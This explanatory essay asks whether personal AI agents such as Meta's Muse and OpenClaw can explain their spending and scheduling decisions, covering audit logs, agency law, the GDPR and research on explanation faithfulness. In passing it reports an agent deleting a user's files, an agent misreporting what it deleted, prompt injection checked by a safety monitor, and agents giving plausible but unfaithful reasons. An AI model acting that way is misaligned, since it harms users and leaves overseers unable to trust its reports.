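# Can a personal AI agent that handles money and appointments explain its decisions to its user?

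## Personal agents that spend money and arrange time

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person, with access to that person's accounts, money, calendar and messages. Unlike a chatbot, which answers one question at a time, it carries out whole tasks by searching shops, filling in forms, writing to other people and paying. It does much of this while its user is asleep or at work, so the user often learns of a decision only afterwards and may want to know the reason for it.

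An agent's explanation of its decisions can fail in several ways. The agent may correctly list what it did without giving a reason. It may give a plausible reason that played no part in the choice. It may give a true reason in terms that someone without training in AI or finance cannot follow. Even a user who understands the whole explanation may not notice that the agent has made a poor purchase. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

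### Muse and OpenClaw

Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Ingham reported in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (2026) that Muse had passed 11 million users in the US and Canada by 9 November. Muse launched in Britain later that month.

According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse keeps working on longer tasks after the user closes the app. It can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate on the user's behalf. It also makes unprompted suggestions and acts on details the user mentioned only once. In one of Meta's examples, it recalls friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner party invitations. It comes back to the user when something changes or when it needs approval, such as to send an email or make a purchase. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that the British version needs separate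 approval for each purchase, even if the shopper has already connected the store and saved a payment method.

Sentinel, a second agent that runs on the same cloud computer as Muse but separately from it, must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Sentinel can allow a proposed action, block it or refer it to the user. Lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised go ahead without further approval from the user. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small step may start to approve by reflex, which can undermine safety.

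Sheasha (2026), an engineer at Meta, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that any agent of this kind will make mistakes and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the data it reads. Meta therefore designed Muse so that it never sees the user's real passwords or card numbers and cannot override Sentinel.

Afterwards, the user can consult what Meta describes as a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. GeekRadar reports that in Britain the activity log records actions and permissions, and that the user can also view the browser session, take over the browser or stop the task. These features help the user see what the agent did and whether it had permission, but Meta does not promise in its announcement to explain why Muse picked one product over another.

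OpenClaw offers similar help as free, open-source software. It was first released in November 2025 under another name, and a non-profit foundation now oversees it. It runs on the user's own hardware, works with language models from several companies, keeps a memory between sessions and replies through ordinary messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. Its documentation lists inbox and calendar summaries, reminders and filling in web forms as everyday uses. Anyone can inspect the code, which helps experts find out how the software handled a request but does little for most other users. The software also carries risks. Axios reports that a Meta employee's OpenClaw agent deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

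### What such an agent consists of

Both products are built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. A language model can write that it will order a washing machine, but to actually order one it needs a harness, which consists of the instructions, tools, memory, permissions and checks that surround the model. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short request in a fixed format, such as a search for certain keywords or a payment of a certain sum to a certain shop. The harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text.

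Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent's work in its developer guide as a cycle in which the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is complete. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* divides a run more finely, into intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming and persistence. During context assembly, the harness puts together the text the model will work from, which may include the user's message, standing instructions, earlier conversation and notes from memory. During inference, the model turns that text into a reply or a tool call. If the harness leaves something out of the context, the model cannot take it into account unless it learned it in training or finds it later with a tool.

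Many models also write a reasoning trace, which is text for their own use before they answer or act. A trace for a shopping task might go through prices and delivery dates line by line. The trace may well give a useful view into the decision, but the model produces it in the same way as any other text, and only experiments can establish how closely it matches the process that led to the decision.

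A record is a log that the software writes as events happen, showing what the agent saw, what it did and what permissions it had. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code, an agent for programmers, saves each message, tool use and result to a text file on the user's computer. The file does not depend on what the model recalls, which matters because each new session starts without the conversation history of earlier ones. If a shopping agent works the same way and its user asks on Friday, in a new session, about Tuesday's purchase, the model that answers has no memory of the choice. It can consult the record if the software supplies it. Otherwise, it can still write a fluent answer from general knowledge of why people buy such things.

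### One decision, from request to report

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a quiet washing machine for under $700 and to arrange a dinner with three friends. The agent narrows the search to machine A, which costs $560 and runs at 54 decibels, and machine B, which costs $640 and runs at 48. It buys B. It also finds an evening for the dinner and moves the user's gym session to make room for it.

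**Request.** The harness can store the user's exact words, but not necessarily how the model interprets them. Anyone can check whether a machine is "under $700", but "quiet" is ambiguous. It could mean below some threshold, say 55 decibels, in which case both machines qualify and the agent should choose A because it is cheaper. It could also mean as quiet as the budget allows, in which case the agent should choose B. The model has to act on some reading, and the record will not contain that reading unless the model writes it down.

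Next, the harness adds stored notes about the user to the context. If the user once mentioned a light sleeper in the house, the notes may include that remark, which the user may have forgotten. A log can list every note that was added, but nobody can tell from the list alone whether a particular note affected the outcome.

When the agent searches for a product, its tool calls record the search terms, the pages returned, their order and the time. But this record covers only what the agent found. A third machine, cheaper than A and quieter than B, may have been listed on a page the agent never opened. An explanation comparing A with B would then be accurate but incomplete, and the user would still have overpaid.

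**Comparison** is the step that a user who asks "why?" usually has in mind. B costs $80 more than A and is 6 decibels quieter. If only price and noise matter, and every decibel matters equally, B is the better buy only for someone who would pay at least $80 ÷ 6, or about $13.33, for each decibel of noise reduction. A feature's attribute weight is how much it counts in a choice. A spreadsheet that ranked washing machines would hold these weights in cells, where the user could see and change them. A language model may not have any such cells. It computes the choice from the context through a vast number of multiplications and additions, and an engineer who saved every intermediate result would still not have a reason that a user could read. A reasoning trace may mention the $80 and the 6 decibels, but nothing in the harness guarantees that the choice depended on them.

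When a permission check applies a fixed rule, such as requiring the agent to ask before every purchase, the explanation is complete once the user has the rule and the fact that triggered it. Sheasha describes a separate safety service in Muse that runs its own models and classifiers over the text going into and out of the main model, to detect threats such as prompt injection (instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or an email). A verdict from one of those models is harder to explain, for the same reason as the comparison of washing machines.

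In Muse, the washing machine order would wait at this point for the user's approval. The gym session might not, if the user had already allowed the agent to change the calendar. Approval is also a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the user gives it after the agent has compared the options. A user who sees machine B, its price and its delivery date can confirm that the order is within budget, but can't compare it with machine A unless the agent shows A too. GeekRadar similarly notes that a shoe order can have the correct total but the wrong size.

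The evidence is best for the agent's actions, and part of it lies outside the agent. The shop issues an order number. Muse can pay through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number and so ties the payment to one purchase. The calendar shows the new time of the gym session, and a well-kept log also includes the old one.

Finally, the agent reports what it did to the user, and may add that it chose B because the user wanted a quiet machine. The harness can store that explanation too, but the model writes it after the event, and an ordinary log contains only the inputs and the outcome to check it against. The explanation fits both, since the user asked for a quiet machine and B is quieter, but it would fit them equally well if the agent had chosen B because B came first on the page.

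The agent follows the same steps to arrange the dinner, but with less information when it compares the options. The user set a budget for the washing machine but never mentioned the gym. By moving the gym session, the agent treated exercise that evening as less important than a dinner on that date, or perhaps only as easier to move. The calendar records the change without showing which of these was the reason.

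### What people say they would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults with some experience of AI about 45 tasks that an agent might do for them, across nine areas of life. Between April and July 2026, each respondent judged one randomly chosen task from each area, for a total of 2,601 judgements. The main question was how much of the task the respondent would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

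Personal finance averaged 2.07, close to "a moderate amount". Communication, which included scheduling, averaged 2.37. Travel had the highest average at 2.40 and mental health the lowest at 1.51. Although the finance average was near the middle, opinions were divided. Respondents would hand over the entire task in 17.0% of the finance judgements and none of it in 18.7%, both slightly above the figures for all areas together (15.0% and 16.0%). In communication, the figure for handing over everything was 25.3%. These tasks only partly resemble the two errands above. The finance tasks included combining information from several accounts and cancelling unused subscriptions, and the scheduling task involved appointments with service providers, which don't put a friendship at risk.

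Respondents trusted an AI agent less than a human worker. On a five-point scale, the agent scored 3.02, the human worker 3.41, and a human and an AI working together 3.43. Trust in the agent had the strongest association with the wish to delegate. After adjustment for the other factors in the model, each additional point of trust was associated with a score 0.47 points higher on the delegation scale. Concern about privacy was high in finance but had no independent association with delegation. A survey of this kind cannot establish that trust leads people to delegate, but if it does, a convincing explanation could lead them to delegate more, whether or not the agent was trustworthy.

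Those who wanted at least some help from AI also described in their own words how it should do the task. In 76.8% of the answers about appointment scheduling, respondents asked the AI to do the job itself, though one wanted it to ask for approval before confirming anything. Wheeler and colleagues see in such answers a preference for "bounded autonomy", where the agent does much of the work and the person keeps the final say. Their counts support this only modestly, since respondents explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override in just 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers.

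Fewer still, 3.3%, asked for sources, evidence, reasoning or confirmation that an action had taken place. One wrote, "Help me schedule and show me why". Another, who wanted to cancel a subscription, asked for proof that the agent had done it, which a good record could supply. People may care about reasons more than the 3.3% suggests. The question asked how the AI should do a hypothetical task, so respondents were not reacting to a real surprise, such as a $640 washing machine. They were also unusually familiar with AI. Of the respondents, 88.2% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, and more than half used language models every day. Someone who has just installed Muse to keep up with the family calendar may need much more explanation.

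## What the agent owes its user by way of explanation

A user who learns that the agent has spent $640 on a washing machine might ask it any of five questions. They sound similar in conversation, but each needs different evidence to answer.

| The user asks | A possible answer | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| What did you do? | I compared machines A and B and bought B for $640. | The record and the shop's order number |
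| Why is this a good choice? | B is 6 decibels quieter than A and within your $700 limit. | The two specifications and the user's own wishes |
| What made you choose it? | I took "quiet" to mean as quiet as the budget allows. | The process that led to the choice |
| What would have changed your mind? | If B had cost more than $700, I would have bought A. | A rerun of the choice with a different price |
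| What will you do next time? | I will show you the cheaper machine before I order. | The agent's later behaviour |

An agent can answer one of these questions well and another badly. A complete log lets it answer only "what did you do?" Even if the agent bought B just because B came first on the page, the user may be right to keep it, since B is quieter and within budget.

In *Explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller describes a shopper who buys a book in a local shop, then goes home and finds an online retailer recommending the same book. The shopper suspects the credit card company of selling purchase data. The retailer explains, through a link, that customers who bought another book, which the shopper had viewed on Thursday, also bought this one. Miller concedes that the real reason may be that the retailer has too many copies to sell, but thinks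 the explanation would still reassure many people. That benefit is doubtful, because an explanation that need not give the real reason is no evidence that the retailer didn't buy the card data.

The true cause of a choice can also be a bad justification for it. If the agent chose B because it came first on the page, saying so would be a faithful answer to "what made you choose it?" but would give the user no reason to keep the machine. The user would still find it useful to know before the next purchase.

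A counterfactual explanation tells the user what would have changed the agent's choice, and it can expose a false account of that choice. Suppose the agent is run again with different prices and switches to A as soon as B costs more than $680. At that price B costs $120 more than A for 6 decibels, so the agent is treating each decibel as worth about $20. An agent that was choosing the quietest machine within the budget would have stayed with B up to $700. The $680 threshold therefore contradicts the answer about "as quiet as the budget allows", even though that answer fits the purchase. But the user can't learn from the threshold whether $20 per decibel is sensible.

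An agent's promise to act differently next time depends on the promise being stored, because a new session starts without the earlier conversation. If the software running the agent enforces the promise as a rule, such as by blocking orders until the user has seen two options, the user can rely on it even if the agent's explanation of an earlier purchase was wrong.

"All three friends were free that evening" may justify moving the gym session, but the user can't tell from that explanation whether the agent considered other evenings, or whether it would have left the session alone if the user had marked it as fixed.

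### How people explain things to each other

People usually do not separate these questions so carefully. They ask "why?" and expect the other person to work out what they want to know. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how people do this, drawing on more than 250 publications, mainly from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complains that AI researchers mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. The people who understand the models best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user.

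Miller's first finding is that everyday explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the foil. People often leave the foil unstated, so "Why did you buy machine B?" could mean "why not the cheaper one?", "why not wait for a sale?" or "why didn't you ask me first?" Citing the 6 decibels would answer only the first question. An agent that cannot tell which foil the user has in mind would do better to ask than to recite the specifications.

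Contrast also makes explaining easier. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that answering a contrastive question requires only the difference between two cases, not knowledge of every cause of the event. If A and B have the same capacity and delivery date, the agent need not mention those features. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks that traditional theories can handle those that are. The paper still recommends contrastive explanations for AI because one case is simpler to explain than a whole model, a practical reason that does not depend on who is right about causation.

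For a shopping agent, the bigger difficulty is choosing the alternative to compare with the agent's pick. The user can't ask "why not machine C?" without knowing that C exists, so a good contrastive explanation also has to include how widely the agent searched.

Everyday explanations are selective too. People pick one or two causes out of many, and Miller notes that cognitive biases influence which ones. Some selection is unavoidable. In his 2019 chapter, Miller says working memory can handle at most about five to seven variables, far fewer than a language model uses. But selection lets an explainer mislead without writing anything false. "I chose B because it is quieter" may be true and still omit a payment from the manufacturer.

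Miller also finds that explanations help people more when they give causes rather than probabilities. "Most buyers who ask for a quiet machine choose this one" is a weak explanation unless the agent also says what those buyers like about it.

Finally, explanations are social. They are part of a conversation, and the explainer fits them to what the listener seems to believe already. A user who set the $700 limit doesn't need to be reminded of it, but if the agent relied on the old remark about a light sleeper, it should mention that. With months of stored notes, a personal agent could judge what to mention better than a shop assistant could. It could also use those notes to find the reason most likely to stop the user from objecting.

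Miller's evidence comes from people explaining things to other people. He extends it to machines partly because Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle argue that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and so will want the same kind of explanation from them. Experiments on contrastive explanations from AI test that extension more directly. In any case, the theory mainly describes what listeners ask for and accept, and an explanation can be contrastive, brief and suited to its listener without being faithful.

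### Before, during and after the task

An agent works over a period of time, so the timing of its explanations also matters. In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Jang and Sundar (2026) argue that agents need less routine back-and-forth with their users than chatbots do, but more communication for oversight. A chatbot's mistake appears on the screen, where the user may spot it, while an agent may take several more steps based on an early mistake before anyone looks. Jang and Sundar propose three types of explanation.

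An action-process explanation covers how the agent understood the goal, what it planned, which steps it took and which tools it used. Jang and Sundar think it helps most before the agent starts, particularly when a mistake would be expensive. For the washing machine, one sentence would tell the user most of what they need to know: "I take 'quiet' to mean as quiet as $700 allows." A user who only wanted something under 55 decibels could correct that before the purchase and save $80, but afterward the sentence would only explain the loss.

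Uncertainty explanations cover what the agent assumed, which sources it relied on and where the result is most likely to be wrong. Many of these doubts arise only while the agent is working, so Jang and Sundar place these explanations during or after the task. The agent might report that the 48-decibel figure for B came from the seller and that it found no independent measurement. A warning during the task helps little unless the user can act on it. Jang and Sundar criticise ChatGPT's agent mode for offering only a pause button and a button to take over the browser, with no way to give the agent a new instruction while it works.

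A coordination explanation tells the user how several agents divided a task, whether they worked independently and how they settled disagreements. Ideally the user gets this before the work begins. Jang and Sundar worry that people will take agreement between agents as a sign of quality, or trust a result because a "specialist" agent produced it. For example, a user could easily mistake approval by Sentinel, Muse's safety agent, for a second opinion on the washing machine, although it is no evidence that B is better value than A.

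The proposal is plausible, but Jang and Sundar did not test it on users. They acknowledge that more explanation can make oversight worse. They write that ChatGPT's agent mode already shows more steps than people can review, and that badly designed explanations can lead people to trust a system too much. Their solution is to let users choose which explanations they see and when. Their evidence includes an experiment in which people felt more in control when they could set the tone and length of a chatbot's answers. Choosing which safety information to see is a very different decision. A lay user who switches off uncertainty explanations because they are tedious may not know what information they will miss.

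### What a human agent would owe

What the user is entitled to is a separate question from what would help them, and the law of agency offers an old model for answering it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The Restatement is a summary of American judge-made law, not a statute, but courts and legislatures widely treat it as authoritative.

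Kolt (2026), a legal scholar writing about AI agents, quotes two sections of the Restatement (Third) of Agency that deal with information. Section 8.11 requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, if the agent knows the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's duties. Section 8.12(3) adds a duty to "keep and render accounts".

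State law contains similar duties. The California Civil Code requires an agent to use ordinary diligence to keep the principal informed of the agent's acts in the course of the agency. In an Arkansas case, an employee who ran a store failed to account for its business. The court held that the employee had to keep an accurate record, account for all receipts and payments, and report to the owner, and that the burden was on the employee. Florida's law on powers of attorney, however, does not require an agent to disclose receipts and transactions unless the principal, a court or certain others ask, or the power of attorney requires it.

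If the user had hired a person to buy the washing machine, that person would have to account for the $640. They would probably also have to mention machine A, since most people would want to know about a cheaper machine that might have suited them. If the manufacturer had offered a commission, the shopper could accept it only with the user's consent, and section 8.06 would require the shopper to disclose all the material facts first. The same section lets principals make clear that they do not want to know certain facts.

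The shopper also could not choose whatever meaning of "quiet" was convenient. As Kolt explains, a human agent must interpret instructions reasonably, in light of what the principal wants, and sometimes has to ask. But a principal who must answer a question at every step gains little from delegating.

These duties mostly concern facts, money and conflicts of interest. Neither section 8.11 nor the duty to account, as Kolt quotes them, requires the shopper to explain their thinking in full. But agents must be honest with their principals, so a shopper who offers a reason may not invent one. A reasonable first standard for a personal agent is likewise that it should report the material facts whether or not the user asks, and should not present a guess about its own motives as knowledge.

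As the law stands, a personal agent owes none of this. A comment in the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, excludes computer programs from being agents and describes them as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, the user bought the washing machine with a tool, much as if they had placed the order themselves, and there is no agent to hold accountable. Kolt points out that the comment applies only "at present" and cites a single article in support. Other scholars disagree about whether this position should change. Kolt uses agency law to analyse the problem but does not claim that it already binds AI systems.

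Even if the law changed, the duty would have to fall on someone. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that none of the likely candidates fits. One company may train the model, another may host it and a third may build the harness, while the user supplies the instructions. Human agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but each of these companies controls only part of what the AI agent does.

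Cheong and colleagues also doubt that an AI agent could fulfil the duty in section 8.11, because the duty assumes that an agent knows what information it has and how it reached its conclusions. In one of their examples, an agent told a researcher that it had deleted some names from memory. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the text of the current session. They also cite a study in which some runs of a model used up to 30 times as much computing as other runs of the same model on the same programming task, so an agent may be unable to forecast even the cost of its own work.

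These objections count strongly against relying on a model's reports about itself, but much less against the duty to keep accounts, which Cheong and colleagues mention only briefly. Software can log a payment without relying on the model's memory of it. In the case of the deleted names, a log of file operations would have shown what the agent removed and from where. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) also lists a duty to keep the principal's property separate and accounted for. A card number that works for only one purchase partly meets this duty.

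The most promising approach is therefore to put the duty on the companies and divide it between them. Cheong and colleagues point to the US Investment Advisers Act, which spreads obligations across several kinds of financial firm. They also suggest shifting the burden of proof to whoever controls the evidence. The Arkansas court placed a similar burden on the employee who ran the store. Under this rule, if a personal agent's log of a disputed payment were missing, the supplier that should have kept it would bear the loss.

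### Explanations of decisions about a person

Most existing rights to an explanation of an automated decision cover decisions that an organisation makes about someone. An agent that buys a washing machine is instead making a decision for its user. How far the existing rules apply to such decisions depends on their details.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to requiring an explanation. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions include decisions that a contract requires and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In both cases, the organisation responsible for the data processing (the controller) must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles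 the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, explained what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it supplied suggested that CK was creditworthy, although according to the Austrian court the actual assessment was that CK was not.

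The Austrian court's expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor and a list of scores covering a year. The CJEU instead held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and the system's complexity did not excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much a change in the personal data would have changed the result. Protecting trade secrets can limit what a company discloses, but it can't justify withholding everything.

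This standard is demanding because "actually applied" rules out a reason that is merely plausible, and the requirement of intelligibility rules out handing over a log and leaving the person to make sense of it. The CJEU stressed in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that the explanation must enable people to understand and challenge the decision. An audit trail like the one in Muse would not meet that test by itself.

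It is less clear whether the standard covers the washing machine order. If the user looked at B and approved the order, even by reflex, the decision was arguably not solely automated. An order under a standing permission is a harder case. It commits the user to paying $640, which looks like a legal effect. If the agent infers from a remark about a light sleeper that the user will pay extra for quiet, it is also analysing personal preferences, which the GDPR includes in its definition of profiling. So there is a reasonable argument that the supplier of such an agent owes its user an explanation. CK's case does not settle this, because the credit assessor was not acting for CK.

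The remedies in Article 22 fit less well, because they help people contest a decision that someone else has the power to make. A user can already overrule their own agent, and a Meta employee who reviewed the purchase could not make the shop take the machine back. The user needs a chance to stop the order, return the machine or correct how the agent weighs noise against price.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is less applicable here. It gives people a right to a clear explanation from the deployer, the organisation using an AI system, when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly harms them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes credit scoring and recruitment but not household shopping. Someone running OpenClaw at home would also not count as a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes people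 who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules on which it depends.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons, or to tell the applicant how to get them. This duty applies to lenders that use algorithms even if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changes or withdraws its separate guidance on algorithms, because the duty comes from the statute and the regulation. If a personal agent applied for a store card to pay for the washing machine and the lender refused, the lender would owe the user its reasons. The agent's role would be to pass them on, but no rule about credit notices would require it to explain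 why it chose that lender.

Britain's Consumer Duty requires financial firms to communicate, and not only about refusals, in a way that retail customers are likely to understand and that equips them to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. A regulated firm that offered its customers a money-managing agent would have to account for this. But the duty applies to regulated financial business, so it does not cover an ordinary shopping agent. It is also meant for customers who still have a decision to make, and the user no longer has one by the time the agent reports that it has bought machine B.

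### Rules written for digital assistants

The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit that drafts proposals for European law, has tried to fill this gap. Its fellows adopted model rules on 15 April 2025 for consumers who use AI-driven assistants in their transactions, according to the institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). The rules are binding only if a legislature enacts them or the parties write them into a contract.

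The main advance in the European Law Institute's model rules is that they separate two contracts. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* describes one between the consumer and the supplier of the assistant, and another between the consumer and the business from which the assistant helps them buy. In the washing machine example, Meta or another supplier would be the other party to the first contract, and the shop would be the other party to the second. The user can then hold the supplier responsible for how the agent chose, separately from the shop that sold the machine. Article 6 of the rules preserves the consumer's control. *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* adds that the rules cover the design of assistants, the contract for supplying them and the supplier's liability to third parties, with obligations that depend on the size of the business.

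An earlier report in the same project, the European Law Institute's *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*, proposed that users should be able to set an assistant's parameters and that suppliers should disclose any they have set in advance. This would work well for an agent that ranks machines by formula. But a language model may have no adjustable weight on noise, so its supplier could disclose every parameter on the settings page and still leave the choice between A and B unexplained.

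One of the project's reporters, Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), lists "traceable decisions" and "reasoned decisions" as separate principles for automated decision-making. This separation is sensible because a supplier can already make every payment traceable, but can give a faithful reason only if someone can establish what drove the model. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* describes a project to draft standard contract terms, due to run until March 2027, so more detailed terms may follow.

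The binding rules on explanation, such as credit notices and Article 86, were therefore largely designed for decisions about people. The GDPR may cover a purchase by the user's own agent, but its remedies are the wrong ones for that case. The Consumer Duty would matter for an agent that a financial firm supplies. The rules that best suit the relationship between user and agent are the duties of human agents, which do not bind software, and model rules that are not yet law.

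### Whether a refund would do instead

A sceptic could reply that this matters little if the agent buys good things and returns the bad ones. Most people use a dishwasher without knowing what makes it stop. A user who can return machine B for free loses little by not knowing why the agent bought it, and might prefer a month of free returns to any explanation. Companies can also measure returns more easily than they can check whether a stated reason is true.

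Miller discusses a version of this argument that he has heard from people in AI, who would rather make models more accurate than make them explainable. He replies that a good overall record gives little reason to trust the result in a single case. If one person in a million needs a certain operation and a test with 99% accuracy screens a million people, about 10,000 of them will be wrongly told that they need surgery. A doctor who could check the reason for each result would catch many of the errors. He also argues that it is wrong to refuse someone a job or parole and tell them only that the model is accurate.

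Both points are weaker when applied to shopping. Buying a washing machine is less serious than having an operation, and the user chose the agent, whereas the job applicant did not choose the software that rejected them. Miller himself accepts that low-stakes decisions need less thorough explanations. For a cheap item that is easy to return, the sceptic is mostly right.

Refunds have limits, though. A user has to notice a mistake before returning anything, and the buyer of a good machine B may never learn that A would have done for $80 less. The agent can therefore overspend a lot even when its user returns few purchases. A refund also corrects only one purchase. If the agent values quiet at $20 per decibel and its user would pay $5, it will make the same mistake with the dishwasher and the fan unless somebody finds the cause. Lost time can't be refunded either. The agent can restore the gym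 session to the calendar only before the evening it was planned for, and it can't unsend a message to a friend.

So the two remedies complement each other. An agent should take up less of its user's attention with explanations when a mistake would do little harm, be easy to notice and be reversible, and more otherwise.

### Requirements for money and for time

For **money**, a personal agent's supplier should ensure that:

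- The software records every payment with its amount, recipient and purpose and the permission that covered it, and the user can read that record later without relying on the model's memory.
- Before a purchase that would be costly to reverse, the user sees the main alternative, the difference in price and how the agent understood any vague instruction.
- The user learns of any payment or other interest that could have influenced the choice without having to ask.
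- A user who asks "why not the cheaper one?" gets a short answer about that difference, how widely the agent searched and what would have changed the outcome. If nothing but the model's own account supports the stated reason, the answer makes that clear.
- When the user corrects the agent, the correction goes into a stored setting or rule that the user can inspect.

For **time**, the requirements are slightly different, because users rarely put a price on their evenings and other people are often involved:

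- The record keeps the old time as well as the new one, along with every message the agent sent in the user's name.
- The agent asks before moving a commitment whose importance the user has never indicated, unless the user has clearly given it that freedom.
- It reports the assumption behind a change, such as "I treated the gym as movable", while the user can still reverse it.
- Its explanation respects the privacy of the other people involved, even where that means leaving out part of the reason.

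## Whether a stated reason matches the decision

A stated reason is faithful if it matches what caused the decision. Suppose the agent reports that it bought machine B "because it is quieter", and engineers then repeat the choice many times with altered listings. If swapping the two noise figures never changes which machine the agent buys, but swapping the brand names always does, then the agent chose by brand and its stated reason is unfaithful.

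The reason is still plausible, because the user asked for a quiet machine. It is also correct, since B runs at 48 decibels and A at 54, and B may well be the better purchase. It is harder to settle whether the reason is honest. A person lies by asserting something they believe to be false, so if the model has no usable information about the brand's influence, the agent is wrong about why it chose B but isn't lying. Training the model not to deceive wouldn't correct that error, because the model would still lack the information.

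A faithful reason can also be incorrect. If the agent had chosen B for its listed noise level, but the seller had misprinted that figure and B was not quieter, "because it is quieter" would match the cause of the choice and still be false.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An agent may cite noise when noise counted a little and the brand counted a lot. The stated reason is then true but leaves out the more important factor. A useful test therefore has to score how faithful a stated reason is, rather than just pass or fail it.

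### Why a fluent reason proves little

An agent with no memory of a purchase can still write a fluent reason for it from general knowledge. The model has learned from text such as reviews, buying guides and forum posts, where people often explain their purchases, so it needs only the request and the outcome to produce a reason that fits.

Specific figures in a stated reason are weak evidence that it matches the decision. Anyone with the two listings could write "B is 6 decibels quieter for $80 more", whether or not those differences affected the agent's choice. An unfaithful reason would read just as well as a faithful one, so the user needs other evidence, such as the agent's behaviour in other cases.

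### Testing a reason by what it predicts

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in related cases. Researchers call this simulatability.

Researchers used to test whether a model's explanations were faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If the model switched to that answer and its explanation left out the professor, the explanation was unfaithful. According to Mayne and colleagues' summary of their work, newer models rarely follow such hints, and Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test no longer works because a model that ignores the hint passes regardless of how well it explains the decisions it does make.

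In the replacement, the model under test receives a case, such as a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a second patient from the same dataset who differs from the first in at most two features. Another model, the predictor, receives the first patient's description, the tested model's answer and the second patient's description. It predicts the tested model's answer for the second patient, once with the explanation and once without it. Finally, the tested model answers for the second patient, and the researchers compare both predictions with that answer.

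The score is called normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, NSG is (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.30, which means the explanations removed 30% of the errors. The formula divides by the room for improvement because a predictor that is already right 80% of the time can gain at most 20 percentage points. An NSG of 1 means the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 means they make no difference, and a negative score means they make predictions worse.

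Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Most of the tasks were medical or commercial judgements, such as whether a cancer will return or an employee will resign. One dataset consisted of moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. The results are averages over five predictor models.

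Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with NSG between 11% and 37%. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, an NSG of 34.7%, but they still got nearly 18% of the cases wrong.

More capable models did not reliably give better explanations. The smallest Qwen model scored lowest, but Gemma 3 4B, which is also small, scored highest, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (28% against 34%). More reasoning before the answer improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score slightly and did not improve GPT-5.2's. The subject made more difference, with an average NSG of 42.8% on the diabetes dataset and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30% on the moral dilemmas, so a reader would have done better to ignore its explanations there.

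Part of the shortfall could come from models answering the same question inconsistently, which no explanation could fully predict. Mayne and colleagues checked this by asking two models the same questions repeatedly, and found that both were consistent enough to be predicted far better than their explanations allowed. An observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most common answer to every question would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from its explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%.

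### When the explanation points the wrong way

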